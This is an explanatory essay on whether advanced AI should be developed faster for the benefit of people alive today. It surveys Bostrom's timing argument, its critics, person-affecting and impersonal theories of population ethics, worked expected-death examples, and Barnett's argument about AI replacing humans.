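# Should AI be developed faster for the sake of people alive today?

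## What is the argument for speeding up AI for people alive today?

Some philosophers, economists and technologists argue that advanced AI should be developed sooner because people alive today stand to gain enormously from it, and many of them do not have long to live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts the death toll at 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. An AI system much better at science than any human might prevent a large share of these deaths and make the survivors rich, but it might also kill everyone. Even someone who cares only about the eight billion people now living therefore faces a hard choice, because some of them will die each year that AI is delayed, but rushing its development raises the chance that it kills them all.

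### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds it. Writers on timing often use the two terms loosely because the difference matters little to their arguments. They also describe a *launch*, as if AI would arrive in a single event. Bostrom grants that it may instead arrive through a long series of gradual advances, but he uses this simplification because it makes the trade-off easier to see.

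*Extinction risk*, often written P(doom), is the probability that a launch kills everyone. It can be much lower than the probability that people lose control of the AI, since an AI outside human control might still leave many people alive.

*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. *Safety work* covers alignment research, testing, monitoring and other precautions. The *rate of safety progress* is the fraction by which another year of this work lowers the risk of extinction from a launch.

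A *delay* is any later arrival of advanced AI, whatever the cause. For example, a tax on data centres could cause one even if it wasn't meant to make AI safer. A *pause* is a deliberate halt to development or deployment.

The *quality-adjusted life-year* (QALY), a unit from health economics, counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as some fraction of one. Bostrom extends this so that a year of life after a successful AI launch can count as two or even ten years of life today.

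On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. In the version most relevant to AI timing, those people are the ones already alive, and someone who never comes to exist has lost nothing.

On an *impersonal view*, the good lives of people who might never exist also count. Extinction would then mean losing eight billion lives plus all the lives that might have followed.

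### The premises and the people who deny them

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The interests of people now alive decide how fast to develop AI, or at least weigh more than anything else.
2. Without advanced AI, nearly all of these people will die within decades.
3. Advanced AI that goes well could prevent much of this death, and would bring great wealth besides.
4. The extinction risk is small enough for people now alive to accept in exchange.
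5. Waiting lowers that risk by too little to make up for the deaths and the lost good years in the meantime.

The conclusion is that advanced AI should come sooner. It depends on the claim about waiting as well as the claim that the risk is acceptable, because someone could think the risk worth taking and still prefer to take it in ten years, when the odds are better.

Longtermists, who think present choices matter most for their effect on the very long-run future, deny that living people's interests settle the question. Other critics accept the focus on living people but object to how the argument measures what is good for them. A tally of life-years leaves out other things people care about. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, that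 people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and even to live in a world they understand.

The argument for speed assumes that only advanced AI would save people alive today from death, which can be disputed. If ordinary medicine, or narrower AI systems built for biology, slowed ageing first, people now alive could wait for a safer launch. Bostrom accepts this and adds that confidently foreseeing such a breakthrough would be enough, because it would raise people's life expectancy without AGI and so make the best launch date later. Sceptics about AI's medical promise object instead that cures would reach today's old people too late. Bostrom makes a similar point about systems just short of AGI, whose discoveries would have to pass through long clinical trials and then spread across the world, but he expects more of superintelligence.

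Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that the risk is unacceptable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly cause human extinction, and they want a global ban. But Bostrom points out that they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically enhanced researchers, so they disagree with him partly about timing. Other critics put the risk far lower but still think that a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is intolerable.

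Many people who want a pause expect AI to be worth having eventually, but think waiting would improve safety enough to justify the delay. Bostrom's own position is less accelerationist than the five premises alone would suggest. He expects safety work to go unusually fast just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the actual system, so his models often favour hurrying to that point and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

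The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Bostrom never discusses whether the people whose lives are at stake have consented to the gamble. This objection holds even if every premise of Bostrom's argument is true.

### How the idea developed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling our galactic supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, even on his most conservative assumptions. He nevertheless argued that utilitarians who want to maximise total well-being should put reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction loses all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by a single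 percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Bostrom then considered utilitarians with a person-affecting view, for whom extinction is bad only for the people it happens to. It would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion or so people alive at the time, a loss he placed in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. If this were the only loss, reducing existential risk would be one very important cause among several. But some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the far future, for example through a breakthrough against ageing, and Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. If extra centuries of life do not rapidly lose their value, even a chance that small is worth a great deal to them.

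People alive today could lose the chance through extinction or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. He wrote that a utilitarian who counts everyone's possible lives should always choose safety over speed, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the two dangers and should put weight on speed. He gave no figure for how much danger the speed would justify.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers both perspectives, which lead to different conclusions. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant part of the book, he judged that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad on the impersonal perspective, since it would bring machine intelligence sooner and with less understanding behind it. The person-affecting perspective favoured speed, because people now living are at risk of dying within the century and advanced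 technology may save them. The summary adds that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life through some specific technology, people with a person-affecting view should again fear extinction, because they could lose centuries of life. The case for speeding up AI then depends on how much of that chance comes from AI.

Bostrom notes in his survey that most of the formal work that followed took the impersonal view. Binder (2021) compared the ongoing background risk of a world without superintelligence with the one-time risk of launching it. In that model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background risk lowers the chance of surviving until launch. In a model by the economist Charles Jones (2024), society can tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality as well as raising economic growth.

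The public version of the argument came from the Silicon Valley venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quoted his belief that medicine is in the stone age compared with what human and machine intelligence could do together, and that AI can save lives "if we let it". In a passage highlighted by Fortune (2023), he went further, claiming that slowing AI down will cause deaths and that preventing the AI that would have saved someone is "a form of murder". In another article a day later, Fortune (2023) asked whether anybody was seriously calling for less AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the people AI could kill.

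The first of these questions matters to the philosophical version too. A policy can slow the most general and dangerous systems while leaving specialised medical tools alone, and the deaths Andreessen had in mind count against such a policy only if the specialised tools would not have prevented them. Bostrom's models try to answer the second question. Matthew Barnett defended acceleration again in 2025, adding an argument about what would be lost if AIs replaced humans, and Bostrom's working paper followed early in 2026. Bostrom had earlier made the standard argument for putting safety before speed, but his working paper was the most detailed argument for speed to date. Its simplest calculation assumes that success would bring lifespans of around 1,400 years. On that assumption, launching would lower the life expectancy of people now alive only if the extinction risk were above 97%.

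### Surgery or Russian roulette

People who oppose the race to superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette. Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy did so in *Nautilus* in 2023, under a headline describing superintelligence as the riskier of the two. The comparison works because a player who stops playing is safe.

Bostrom writes, against Yudkowsky and Soares, that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since people alive today are not safe without AI either. He compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly growing daily chance of a fatal cardiac event. Bypass surgery carries a much higher chance of death during the operation but, if it succeeds, gives many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how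 bad life with the disease is, how much the patient cares about distant years, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available later. In the case of AI, further safety work corresponds to the more skilful surgeon.

Comparing the launch of superintelligence to risky heart surgery corrects a real mistake, since people would also die in a world without superintelligence. But the comparison makes assumptions too. The heart patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has 40 years by Bostrom's own round figure. For a healthy twenty-year-old, a closer comparison would be a dangerous operation now for an illness that will come in old age. And when a heart patient dies in surgery, the patient's children live on, whereas a failed launch would kill them too and rule out any grandchildren. A person-affecting view that counts only the living includes the children's deaths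 but not the missing grandchildren, so the surgery comparison more or less fits. On an impersonal view, the missing generations are most of the loss, and Russian roulette seems the better comparison because a species would be risking a potentially very long future on one pull of the trigger.

Kulveit also objected that the analogy gives the patient no say and leaves a utilitarian planner to schedule the operation. Bostrom replied on LessWrong that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can still help inform it, whoever ought to decide in the case of AI.

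### One lens, or a verdict?

Bostrom describes the models in his paper as different ways of looking at the problem, leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, and concludes that the results do not on their own support any particular policy. At the top of the LessWrong version, he added that judging which timeline is best all things considered would require weighing other important factors, and that the planned impersonal half "might never get done". In the comments, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that he would not endorse it all things considered. He said it might be a component of some more complex view, or a caucus in a "moral parliament", where rival moral theories hold seats and bargain.

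Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that a paper exploring a moral assumption should keep to the form "if you believe this, then that follows", and that Bostrom's paper repeatedly drops the condition. His main example was a line in the conclusion that calls surgery the appropriate analogy, without qualification. Bostrom asked how the assumption could be more up front than in the title, which ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Habryka replied that existing people care about the future of humanity, so considerations for existing people are very different from a person-affecting view.

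Bostrom also pointed out that several of his earlier papers work out what follows from an impersonal perspective, which he thinks is even further from how governments actually decide. Working out the implications of a serious theory is normal practice in philosophy, so this is a fair defence of writing the paper, but a weaker defence of how he wrote it. *Astronomical Waste* argued for its conclusion from the impersonal perspective and then spent a whole section on the person-affecting one, while the 2026 paper only defines the impersonal perspective and promises to return to it. The abstract does name the person-affecting stance, so a careful reader will not miss it. But Habryka is right about the surgery line, and it is not the only sentence that is stronger than its support. The PDF's introduction says that our individual life expectancy is "clear[ly]" higher if superintelligence comes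 reasonably soon, but that depends on estimates of medical benefit and risk, not on any moral view. The LessWrong version of the sentence has "plausible" instead of "clear".

Häggström is harsher, calling the person-affecting caveat "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as the mere output of a calculation. This is a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Häggström accepts that Bostrom stated the restriction explicitly but objects to Bostrom's priorities, because researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they put off to a future that may not arrive.

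Kulveit had predicted that people would quote the paper's surgery metaphor and harbour slogan as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said the same thing happens to much of his writing. The economics blog Marginal Revolution announced the paper in a post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that consisted of the abstract. The abstract includes the person-affecting stance, the surgery metaphor and the slogan, but the statement that no particular policy follows is in the body of the paper.

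## Which moral theories count only existing people, and what do they say about the pace of AI?

Bostrom uses "person-affecting" for a perspective that counts only people now alive, but philosophers use it for a family of views, some of which give weight to people who do not exist yet. This matters for AI because, with one plausible set of numbers, we should want advanced AI at once if we count only people alive today, but should want to wait ten years if we also count a few billion later lives.

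### Making people happy and making happy people

The slogan for these theories comes from a 1973 essay on population by the philosopher Jan Narveson: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Parents who get treatment for a sick child do something good for that child, but a couple who decide against having a child deprive nobody, because there is no child to be worse off. On Narveson's view, the happiness the child would have had gives the couple no moral reason to have the child.

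The philosopher Hilary Greaves states the idea as a principle in *Population axiology*, a survey of theories that compare outcomes with different populations. The principle is that adding a person to the world, while leaving everyone else as well off as before, makes things neither better nor worse. Many people would restrict this to lives worth living, because an extra life of pure suffering seems to make things worse.

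"Neither better nor worse" can't mean "equally good". Suppose you could add someone with a well-being of 5, or the same person with a well-being of 100. If each addition left the world as good as it was, the two enlarged worlds would be equally good, but the second is clearly better. Greaves takes this argument from John Broome. People who want to keep the slogan have therefore proposed several more careful accounts of it.

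Derek Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, an article he submitted the day before he died, opens with a case that resembles a successful launch of superintelligence. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Would that be bad? It would be worse for nobody. Someone who thinks this settles the matter can appeal to two principles:

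- The *Narrow Telic Principle*, which is about outcomes: one outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one.
- The *Narrow Deontic Principle*, which is about acts: an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one.

Parfit thought both were deeply mistaken, given what our successors might achieve over the next million or billion years, though he granted that this wasn't obvious. He also described a *Weak Narrow Principle*, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it would be worse for people. On this principle, other things could also make an outcome better or worse.

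None of these principles ranks two outcomes when each is worse for someone than the other. The timing of AI involves such a choice, because some people now alive would die waiting for a late launch and others would lose decades of life if an early launch went wrong. To choose between the two, a person with a narrow view also needs a rule for weighing gains against losses. Greaves uses the simplest rule and adds up the well-being of everyone who counts.

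### Who counts

Greaves, following the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, distinguishes three views by whose well-being they add up. *Presentism* counts only people who exist at the time of the choice. *Actualism* counts only people who exist at some time in the world as it turns out, including people in the future. In a choice between two options, *necessitarianism* counts only people who would exist either way.

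All three fit Narveson's slogan, because a child whom a couple decide not to have doesn't exist now, will never exist, and would have existed under only one of their options.

Bostrom's perspective is presentist, but his argument doesn't depend on presentism alone. In practice, presentists and necessitarians agree almost completely about AI, because a change in its pace changes which people will exist. This matters because Greaves finds few, if any, serious defenders of presentism. Necessitarianism has more support. David Heyd argued for it explicitly, and Peter Singer discussed it with sympathy under the name "the prior existence view". Actualism is perhaps the most popular of the three.

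### Why the pace of AI changes who will exist

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, argued that each person's existence depends on when they were conceived. If your parents had conceived a child a few seconds earlier or later, that child would almost certainly have grown from a different one of the millions of sperm. Some philosophers think the child could still have been you, so to avoid controversy Parfit claimed only that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived you within a month of the time they did.

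Large social changes alter the timing of conceptions everywhere. Parfit imagined a community choosing between two economic policies, one of which gives a slightly higher standard of living over the next century. Depending on the policy, people would increasingly marry different partners, and even the same couples would conceive at different times. The share of people who owe their existence to the choice would grow, and after one or two centuries, he thought, probably nobody in the community would have existed under both policies. He asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

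When superintelligence arrives would probably affect who is born at least as much as railways did. It would affect which jobs exist, where people live, whom they meet, and when they feel ready for children. If a launch led to cures for ageing, many couples might put off having children for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split-second delay in conception would very probably change which sperm fertilises the egg. On this stricter standard, the two populations would start to diverge soon after the decision, because the news would change when couples conceived. On Parfit's one-month standard it would take longer, especially in places the decision was slow to affect.

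Another, simpler reason is that if a launch kills everyone, nobody conceives any more children. So someone who would be conceived a year after an early launch will exist only if that launch succeeds.

The people who will exist whatever happens with AI are those alive now, those already in the womb, and some of the children conceived soon after the decision. With roughly 130 million births a year, about 100 million current pregnancies will end in a birth, adding a little over 1% to the present population. A necessitarian thinking about the date of superintelligence therefore counts almost the same people as a presentist.

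For smaller choices, presentism and necessitarianism can count different people. If one company releases one product a week late, most of the children conceived next month might exist either way, so a necessitarian would count them even though they don't exist yet. Whom a necessitarian counts also depends on which options are available, since adding a third option can exclude people who would exist under only the first two.

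These facts about conception create the *non-identity problem*. Suppose a hasty launch leaves humanity alive but badly governed, and people in 2150 have lives that are worth living but much poorer than the lives other people might have had after a slower launch. They couldn't say the haste was worse for them, since without it they would never have existed. Parfit made the same point about a cheap energy policy that speeds up global warming and kills many people centuries later. On the narrow principles, such a policy doesn't make things go worse and cannot be wrong. Parfit took this as a decisive reason to reject those principles.

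### Wide views

In a small example of Parfit's replacement, Clare can conceive a child now who will die at forty from a disease, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But conceiving now would not be worse for the child with the disease, who would otherwise never exist.

Parfit's solution, which follows Jeff McMahan, is that causing someone to have a life worth living is good for that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. He called this an *existential benefit*. His *Wide Principle* is that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have benefited people, even if they are different people. By conceiving now, Clare benefits one child much less than she could have benefited another.

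In 1984 Parfit rejected wide principles because they seemed to imply what he called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, the claim that, for any number of people with excellent lives, some much larger number of people with lives barely worth living would be better. According to *On Parfit's Wide Dual Principle* (2019), he returned to the idea more than thirty years later. This time he considered both the total benefit an outcome gives people and how much it benefits each person, so that large numbers of people would not always decide which outcome is better.

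Parfit concluded that it would be wrong to end history so that we could live for a thousand years, because we would gain much less than very many future people would gain from humanity's survival. He added that increasing or ignoring existential risks would be similarly wrong. His view is as person-affecting as Bostrom's perspective, since it explains everything by what is good or bad for particular people, but it gives great weight to people who don't yet exist.

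### Fast and Slow for people alive now

An example with invented numbers shows how far the views differ. There are 8.2 billion people alive, and they have two options:

- **Fast:** launch superintelligence now, with a 10% risk of killing everyone. If it goes well, cures for ageing and disease arrive at once.
- **Slow:** launch in ten years, when the risk has fallen to 4%. About 650 million of the people alive now die in the meantime.

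The figure of 650 million deaths is an assumption. It is slightly more than ten years of deaths at Bostrom's figure of 62 million a year, because the people alive today will be getting older. The risks are also assumptions, chosen to put the two options close together so that small moral differences show up.

For a presentist who counts deaths, Fast leads to 820 million expected deaths, or 10% of 8.2 billion people. Under Slow, 650 million people die while waiting, and a 4% risk to the remaining 7.55 billion adds about 302 million expected deaths, for a total of roughly 950 million. Fast is therefore better, with about 130 million fewer expected deaths. An average person alive today has a 90% chance of living to see the cures under Fast and about an 88% chance under Slow.

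Modest changes to these assumptions would reverse the result. If safety work cuts the risk from 10% to 4% in ten years, it removes about 9% of the remaining risk each year. If it removed 14% a year instead, the risk would fall to roughly 2.2%, and Slow would be slightly better. Slow would also be slightly better if the initial risk were 12% instead of 10% and the risk under Slow stayed at 4%.

Fast's advantage is even smaller when measured in years of life. On Bostrom's assumption that a successful launch gives people about 1,400 more years, the average person now alive can expect 1,260 years under Fast and about 1,247 under Slow. The Slow figure includes up to ten ordinary years that everyone gets before facing any risk from the launch, which a count of deaths leaves out. If the cures gave people less than about 600 years, those ordinary years would make Slow the better option. This helps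 to explain why the present-people case for acceleration depends so much on very long lives after success.

A necessitarian would also count the roughly 100 million people in the womb. Counting them adds 10 million expected deaths to Fast and slightly fewer to Slow, which doesn't change the result.

The presentist's sum would change over time. Under Slow, perhaps 1.3 billion people would be born before the launch. They don't count today, but a presentist deciding in ten years whether to go ahead would have to include them.

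Some philosophers would refuse to compare the two options at all. Narveson also wrote that whether one prefers more or fewer people is "a matter of taste". Greaves describes a natural development of this remark, on which one outcome can be better than another only if exactly the same people exist in both. Any real change in the pace of AI would alter who will exist, so this view gives no overall ranking of Fast and Slow, even if Slow made extinction far less likely. Ralf Bader defends a milder version, in which outcomes are incomparable only when the numbers of people differ. Fast and Slow would almost never produce exactly equal numbers, so they would almost always be incomparable on his view too.

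### Adding people who do not exist yet

For everyone else, the answer depends on how we count later people. Suppose 100 billion people would be born after a successful launch under either option, and nearly all of them would be different people in the two cases.

Actualism has the strange result that actualists approve of whichever option humanity chose, provided it worked. Greaves uses a simple version that adds up the well-being of actual people. If humanity chooses Fast and it succeeds, those people include the 100 billion born after it, hardly any of whom would have existed under Slow, so Fast was far better. If humanity chooses Slow and it succeeds, the actual people are the 100 billion born after Slow, so Slow was better. If Fast fails, the only actual people are those who died in the launch, and their interests favoured Slow.

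This makes actualism a poor guide to a choice not yet made, since an actualist has to know what people will choose before working out what they should choose. An actualist could avoid this problem by denying that existing is better for anyone than never existing. Later people with good lives would then not affect the comparison, leaving mainly the interests of people now alive, which favour Fast.

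#### Wide views without a benefit from existing

A wide view doesn't have to treat being created as a benefit. Greaves surveys some theories that aim to minimise harm. On these theories, a person who exists in an outcome is harmed by the amount their well-being falls short of the best they could have had, and people who don't exist in that outcome suffer no harm. In its basic form, a theory like this treats any two outcomes with entirely different populations as equally good. Christopher Meacham's version avoids this by matching people in one outcome with counterparts in the other.

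In the AI example, someone with a view of this kind would match the people born after Fast with people born after Slow and compare how their lives go. Extinction would still be bad only because of the harm to those it killed, since people who are never born have no lives to compare.

If later lives were equally good after either launch, counting people born later would strengthen the case for Fast. Under Slow, 1.3 billion people are born before the launch, and its 4% risk adds about 52 million expected early deaths among them. Their counterparts under Fast are born after the launch and never face that risk. The gap in favour of Fast therefore grows from about 130 million to about 180 million deaths.

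However, this view is extremely sensitive to the quality of later lives. Suppose ten more years of preparation also led to better institutions, which slightly improved the lives of people born after Slow. An improvement worth about 0.2% of a life for each of 100 billion people would outweigh the 180 million deaths. If the extra decade instead made things worse, for example by letting a dictator get control of the technology, the case for Fast would be stronger. So a person with this view should care much more about the state of the world at launch than about the launch date.

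#### The asymmetry

Most people who accept Narveson's slogan make an exception for terrible lives. Theron Pummer calls this the *Procreation Asymmetry* in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. We are not morally required to create people just because they would be happy, but we are required not to create people because they would be miserable. One explanation is that creating a miserable person leaves somebody with a complaint, while failing to create a happy person leaves nobody who could complain. Parfit thought this could only be a difference of degree.

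With the asymmetry, it matters whether a bad AI future contains suffering. Suppose that in one failure out of ten, the AI that kills everyone also creates 100 billion beings with miserable lives. The expected number of miserable lives is then 1 billion under Fast (a 1% chance) and 400 million under Slow (a 0.4% chance). If each miserable life is as bad as the death of someone now alive, Fast's 600 million additional miserable lives outweigh its advantage of 130 million fewer deaths, and Slow is better. The two options would be equal if each of these worst cases contained about 22 billion miserable lives.

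Bostrom's paper leaves this possibility for another time, listing digital minds with moral status among the "arcane" considerations, together with theology and the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. He thinks such considerations are important but harder to handle. Still, someone who accepts both his focus on existing people and the asymmetry should see leaving out digital minds as a large omission.

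The asymmetry can also favour Fast. Successful futures would probably contain some miserable lives, and the happy lives wouldn't make up for them, because the asymmetry gives happy lives no positive weight. Slow leads to a surviving civilisation 96% of the time and Fast only 90% of the time. If each successful future contained 10 billion miserable lives over its whole history, Slow's extra chance of survival would add 600 million expected miserable lives. This would exactly cancel its advantage in avoiding the worst failures, and the deaths of people now alive would again favour Fast. For a strict believer in the asymmetry, the choice therefore depends on whether most future suffering would come from launches that fail or from civilisations that survive, and nobody knows which.

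#### Wide views that count existing as a benefit, and the total view

On Parfit's Wide Principle, the 100 billion later people matter because existing would be good for them. They exist if the launch succeeds, which is six percentage points more likely under Slow. If giving someone a good life counts as much as saving one, Slow is better when a successful future would contain more than 2.2 billion later people, since 6% of 2.2 billion is about 130 million. At today's birth rate, 2.2 billion people are born in about 17 years.

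One could give less weight to the benefit of being brought into existence. Parfit described *two-tier views*, on which we have reasons not to make future people's lives worse, but these reasons are weaker when the effects are worse for no particular person. Someone with a similar attitude might count creating a good life as one-tenth as important as saving one. The threshold would then be 22 billion people, and at one-hundredth it would be 220 billion. A civilisation that lasted a few thousand years at its present size would exceed both thresholds.

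Parfit's second consideration, the benefit to each person, doesn't support Fast much either. People in the additional futures under Slow live long, good lives, so Slow does not gain by adding large numbers of poor lives.

The wide view's verdict depends on people continuing to have children, or on some other source of new lives. In Parfit's opening case, people who live for a thousand years have no children. If something similar happened after a successful launch, there would be few later people to benefit, and the wide view would give nearly the same answer as the narrow one. So if superintelligence lets us live for centuries, today's birth rates may be a poor basis for estimating how many people would follow.

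On the *total view*, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, which is the number of people who ever live multiplied by their average well-being. A life is worth living if its well-being is above zero. Someone who holds this view counts the later lives at full weight, as in the first version of the wide calculation. Because the view is impersonal, they don't need to claim that anyone benefits from existing.

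A total utilitarian would also object to losing ten years of a much better world. But even if the ten years under Slow were worth nothing, Slow would still be better if a successful civilisation lasted more than 160 years, because a 96% chance of all but the first ten years would then be worth more than a 90% chance of all of them. *Astronomical Waste* makes the same argument on a larger scale.

The total view could support Fast if the AIs that replaced us had good lives, because a launch that killed everyone but left a flourishing AI civilisation would not lose most of the future's value. If the AI lives were worth half as much as the human lives they replaced, the threshold for preferring Slow would only double, to 4.4 billion later people. If they were worth just as much, the risk to later generations would drop out of the calculation and the total view would favour Fast. According to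 the forum post *Repugnance and replacement*, many moral views, including some person-affecting ones, would in principle endorse killing humans and replacing them with much better-off beings. Presentism and narrow forms of necessitarianism would not endorse this.

So a presentist and a total utilitarian could both support acceleration, though each would be appalled by the other's reasons. The presentist would ignore everyone who comes later, and the total utilitarian, apart from the deaths themselves, would not care whether those who come later are human.

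The verdicts below all use the same figures. Unless stated otherwise, a created life, or a miserable one, counts as much as one death.

| View | Whose interests count | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People alive at the time of the choice | Fast, by about 130 million deaths | How quickly safety work lowers the risk; very long lives after success, if one counts years instead of deaths |
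| Necessitarianism | People who exist under both options | Fast, by nearly the same margin | The same, and the choice being large enough to change who will exist |
| Incomparability between different populations | Everyone, but only when the same people exist in both outcomes | None | Any difference at all in who exists |
| Actualism | Everyone who ever exists in the actual world | Whichever option people choose, if it succeeds | What people choose, and whether existing can be better than never existing |
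| Wide view, no benefit from existing | People now alive, and later people matched with counterparts | Fast, by about 180 million deaths | Whether ten years of preparation would make later lives even 0.2% better |
| The asymmetry, added to presentism | People now alive, and later people with miserable lives | Slow, if one failure in ten creates more than 22 billion miserable lives | Whether suffering comes mainly from failed launches or from surviving civilisations |
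| Wide view, existing as a benefit | Everyone who would have a life in either outcome | Slow, if more than 2.2 billion people come later | Whether people go on having children, and the weight of existential benefits |
| Total view | All well-being, whoever has it | Slow, if a good future lasts more than 160 years | Whether AI successors would have lives as valuable as ours |

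## Is it defensible to leave future people out?

In the Fast and Slow example, a presentist favours launching superintelligence now, while someone who thinks it good to bring happy people into existence favours waiting ten years, so long as enough people come later. Much of the case for speed therefore depends on whether we may leave those later people out. The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks we may not. In a forum post, *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024), he writes that if adding happy people to the world is morally neutral, effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers) are probably spending far too much on preventing extinction. If it isn't, he says, the whole world is probably spending far too little.

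### Reasons to leave them out

Narveson's slogan appeals to many people because not creating someone seems to wrong nobody. Thornley argues against this view in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), but he acknowledges its appeal. If we decline to create a person who would have had a good life, no existing person is worse off, so this looks like a "victimless crime", and perhaps no crime at all. He also has the opposite intuition, because future lives could contain the joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives valuable. Philosophers disagree about which intuition is more convincing, so he calls it a draw and turns to arguments.

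The victimless reasoning has a gap. *Against person-affecting views* (2009), a blog post, agrees that it makes little sense to want happy people to exist for *their* sake, since there is no "they" if they never exist. But we can have a reason to create them without owing it to them, because how well their lives would go also matters to how we can make the world better. The absence of a victim therefore shows at most that nobody has a complaint. Neutrality also requires believing that the world can't be better unless it is better for somebody, which is the narrow principle that Parfit rejected.

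Another reason to leave future people out is that, once counted, they may outweigh everyone else. *It's good to create happy people*, an essay that defends counting them, reports an estimate by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill that each dollar spent on reducing existential risk adds ten billion to the expected number of future people. That is more than the number of people now alive, so if expected future people count as much as living ones, the dollar does more good than saving everyone on Earth. In a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one defender of acceleration put the number of possible people above 10<sup>23</sup> and complained that billions of real people become "a rounding error". With that many possible people, lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in twelve trillion is worth as much as saving all 8.2 billion people alive today.

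This is a serious objection to adding up lives without limit, but it doesn't support giving future people no weight. If you simply added everyone up, eight billion strangers would also outweigh your own family, yet most of us give strangers some weight without letting their numbers decide everything. Someone could treat later generations the same way, for example by counting humanity's survival as a great good whose value doesn't keep growing with every extra galaxy people settle. Such a view is untidy, and it might still favour waiting.

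People also doubt that we can foresee the effects of our choices over millions of years. Habryka, who thinks future people matter a great deal, accepts much of this. He said that governments already give the future too much weight relative to their ability to predict it, and that he expects neither nuclear waste nor climate change to matter by the time their largest effects are due. He makes an exception for extinction, because we know that if everyone dies, a country will have no citizens in 500 years. It is much harder to predict whether a particular delay would lower the risk of extinction, but that question concerns the next few decades, and presentists need the answer just as much. So uncertainty about the distant future gives us little reason to ignore future people in this case, unless something valuable would carry on after we were gone.

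### Barnett's replacement argument

In a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, Matthew Barnett argued against the usual case for delay, which combines the argument of *Astronomical Waste* with the claim that more time for safety research would lower the risk from AI. He replied that something valuable might well carry on.

Barnett compares an AI takeover with an asteroid strike. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would end any chance of a later civilisation, so nearly all future value would be lost. An AI takeover would be different, because the AIs might build their own civilisation and spread across the universe. If they were sentient, or had preferences that mattered, that civilisation could contain enormous value. Utilitarians don't care which species has the well-being, so Barnett argues that someone who wants as much total value as possible can't condemn this outcome just because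 humans would be gone.

Many effective altruists condemn an AI takeover anyway. Barnett thinks this reveals a preference for the human species as a category, which he calls speciesist. He compares the takeover to ordinary generational change, in which everyone alive eventually dies and different people take over the world.

Barnett writes that human extinction would be a moral disaster because everyone then alive would die. But if those deaths are what make extinction so bad, we also have to count the living people who would die during a delay, many of whom advanced AI might have saved. He thinks that, from the point of view of people alive today, delay makes sense only for someone who is unusually averse to risk or very confident that AI will cause extinction, which he suggests means a probability above 50%. For those who put the risk relatively low, "such as below 15%", he thinks acceleration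 is the more pragmatic choice. He gives no verdict for the range in between.

The argument implies that supporters of delay who appeal to the long-term future must also count the AIs' future, and that those who appeal to the people AI would kill must also count the people who would die during the delay.

Barnett's thresholds are the weakest part of his argument because they are based on the size of the risk, while the decision to delay depends on how much the delay would reduce that risk. In the comments, he estimated that a ten-year pause would lead to the deaths of about 8.3% of the people now alive. If the risk is 12%, below his lower threshold, and ten years of work would cut it to 2%, launching now would kill 12% of living people on average. Waiting would lead to the deaths of about 10%, so they should wait. If the risk is 60% and ten years of work would cut it only to 59%, waiting would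 lead to the deaths of about 62%. Launching now would then be slightly better than launching in ten years, although never launching might be better than either.

In the discussion under the post, Barnett himself used the better measure. He took a commenter's old estimate of a 2% risk, supposed that a ten-year pause would halve it, and noted that this one-point reduction is much smaller than 8.3%. The commenter replied that his 2% was deliberately low and that he expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. But he agreed that a pause that reduced it by less than about one point a year would be bad if future lives counted for nothing. They disagreed much more about how fast safety research could go than about the ethics of counting living people.

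### Would an AI civilisation be as good?

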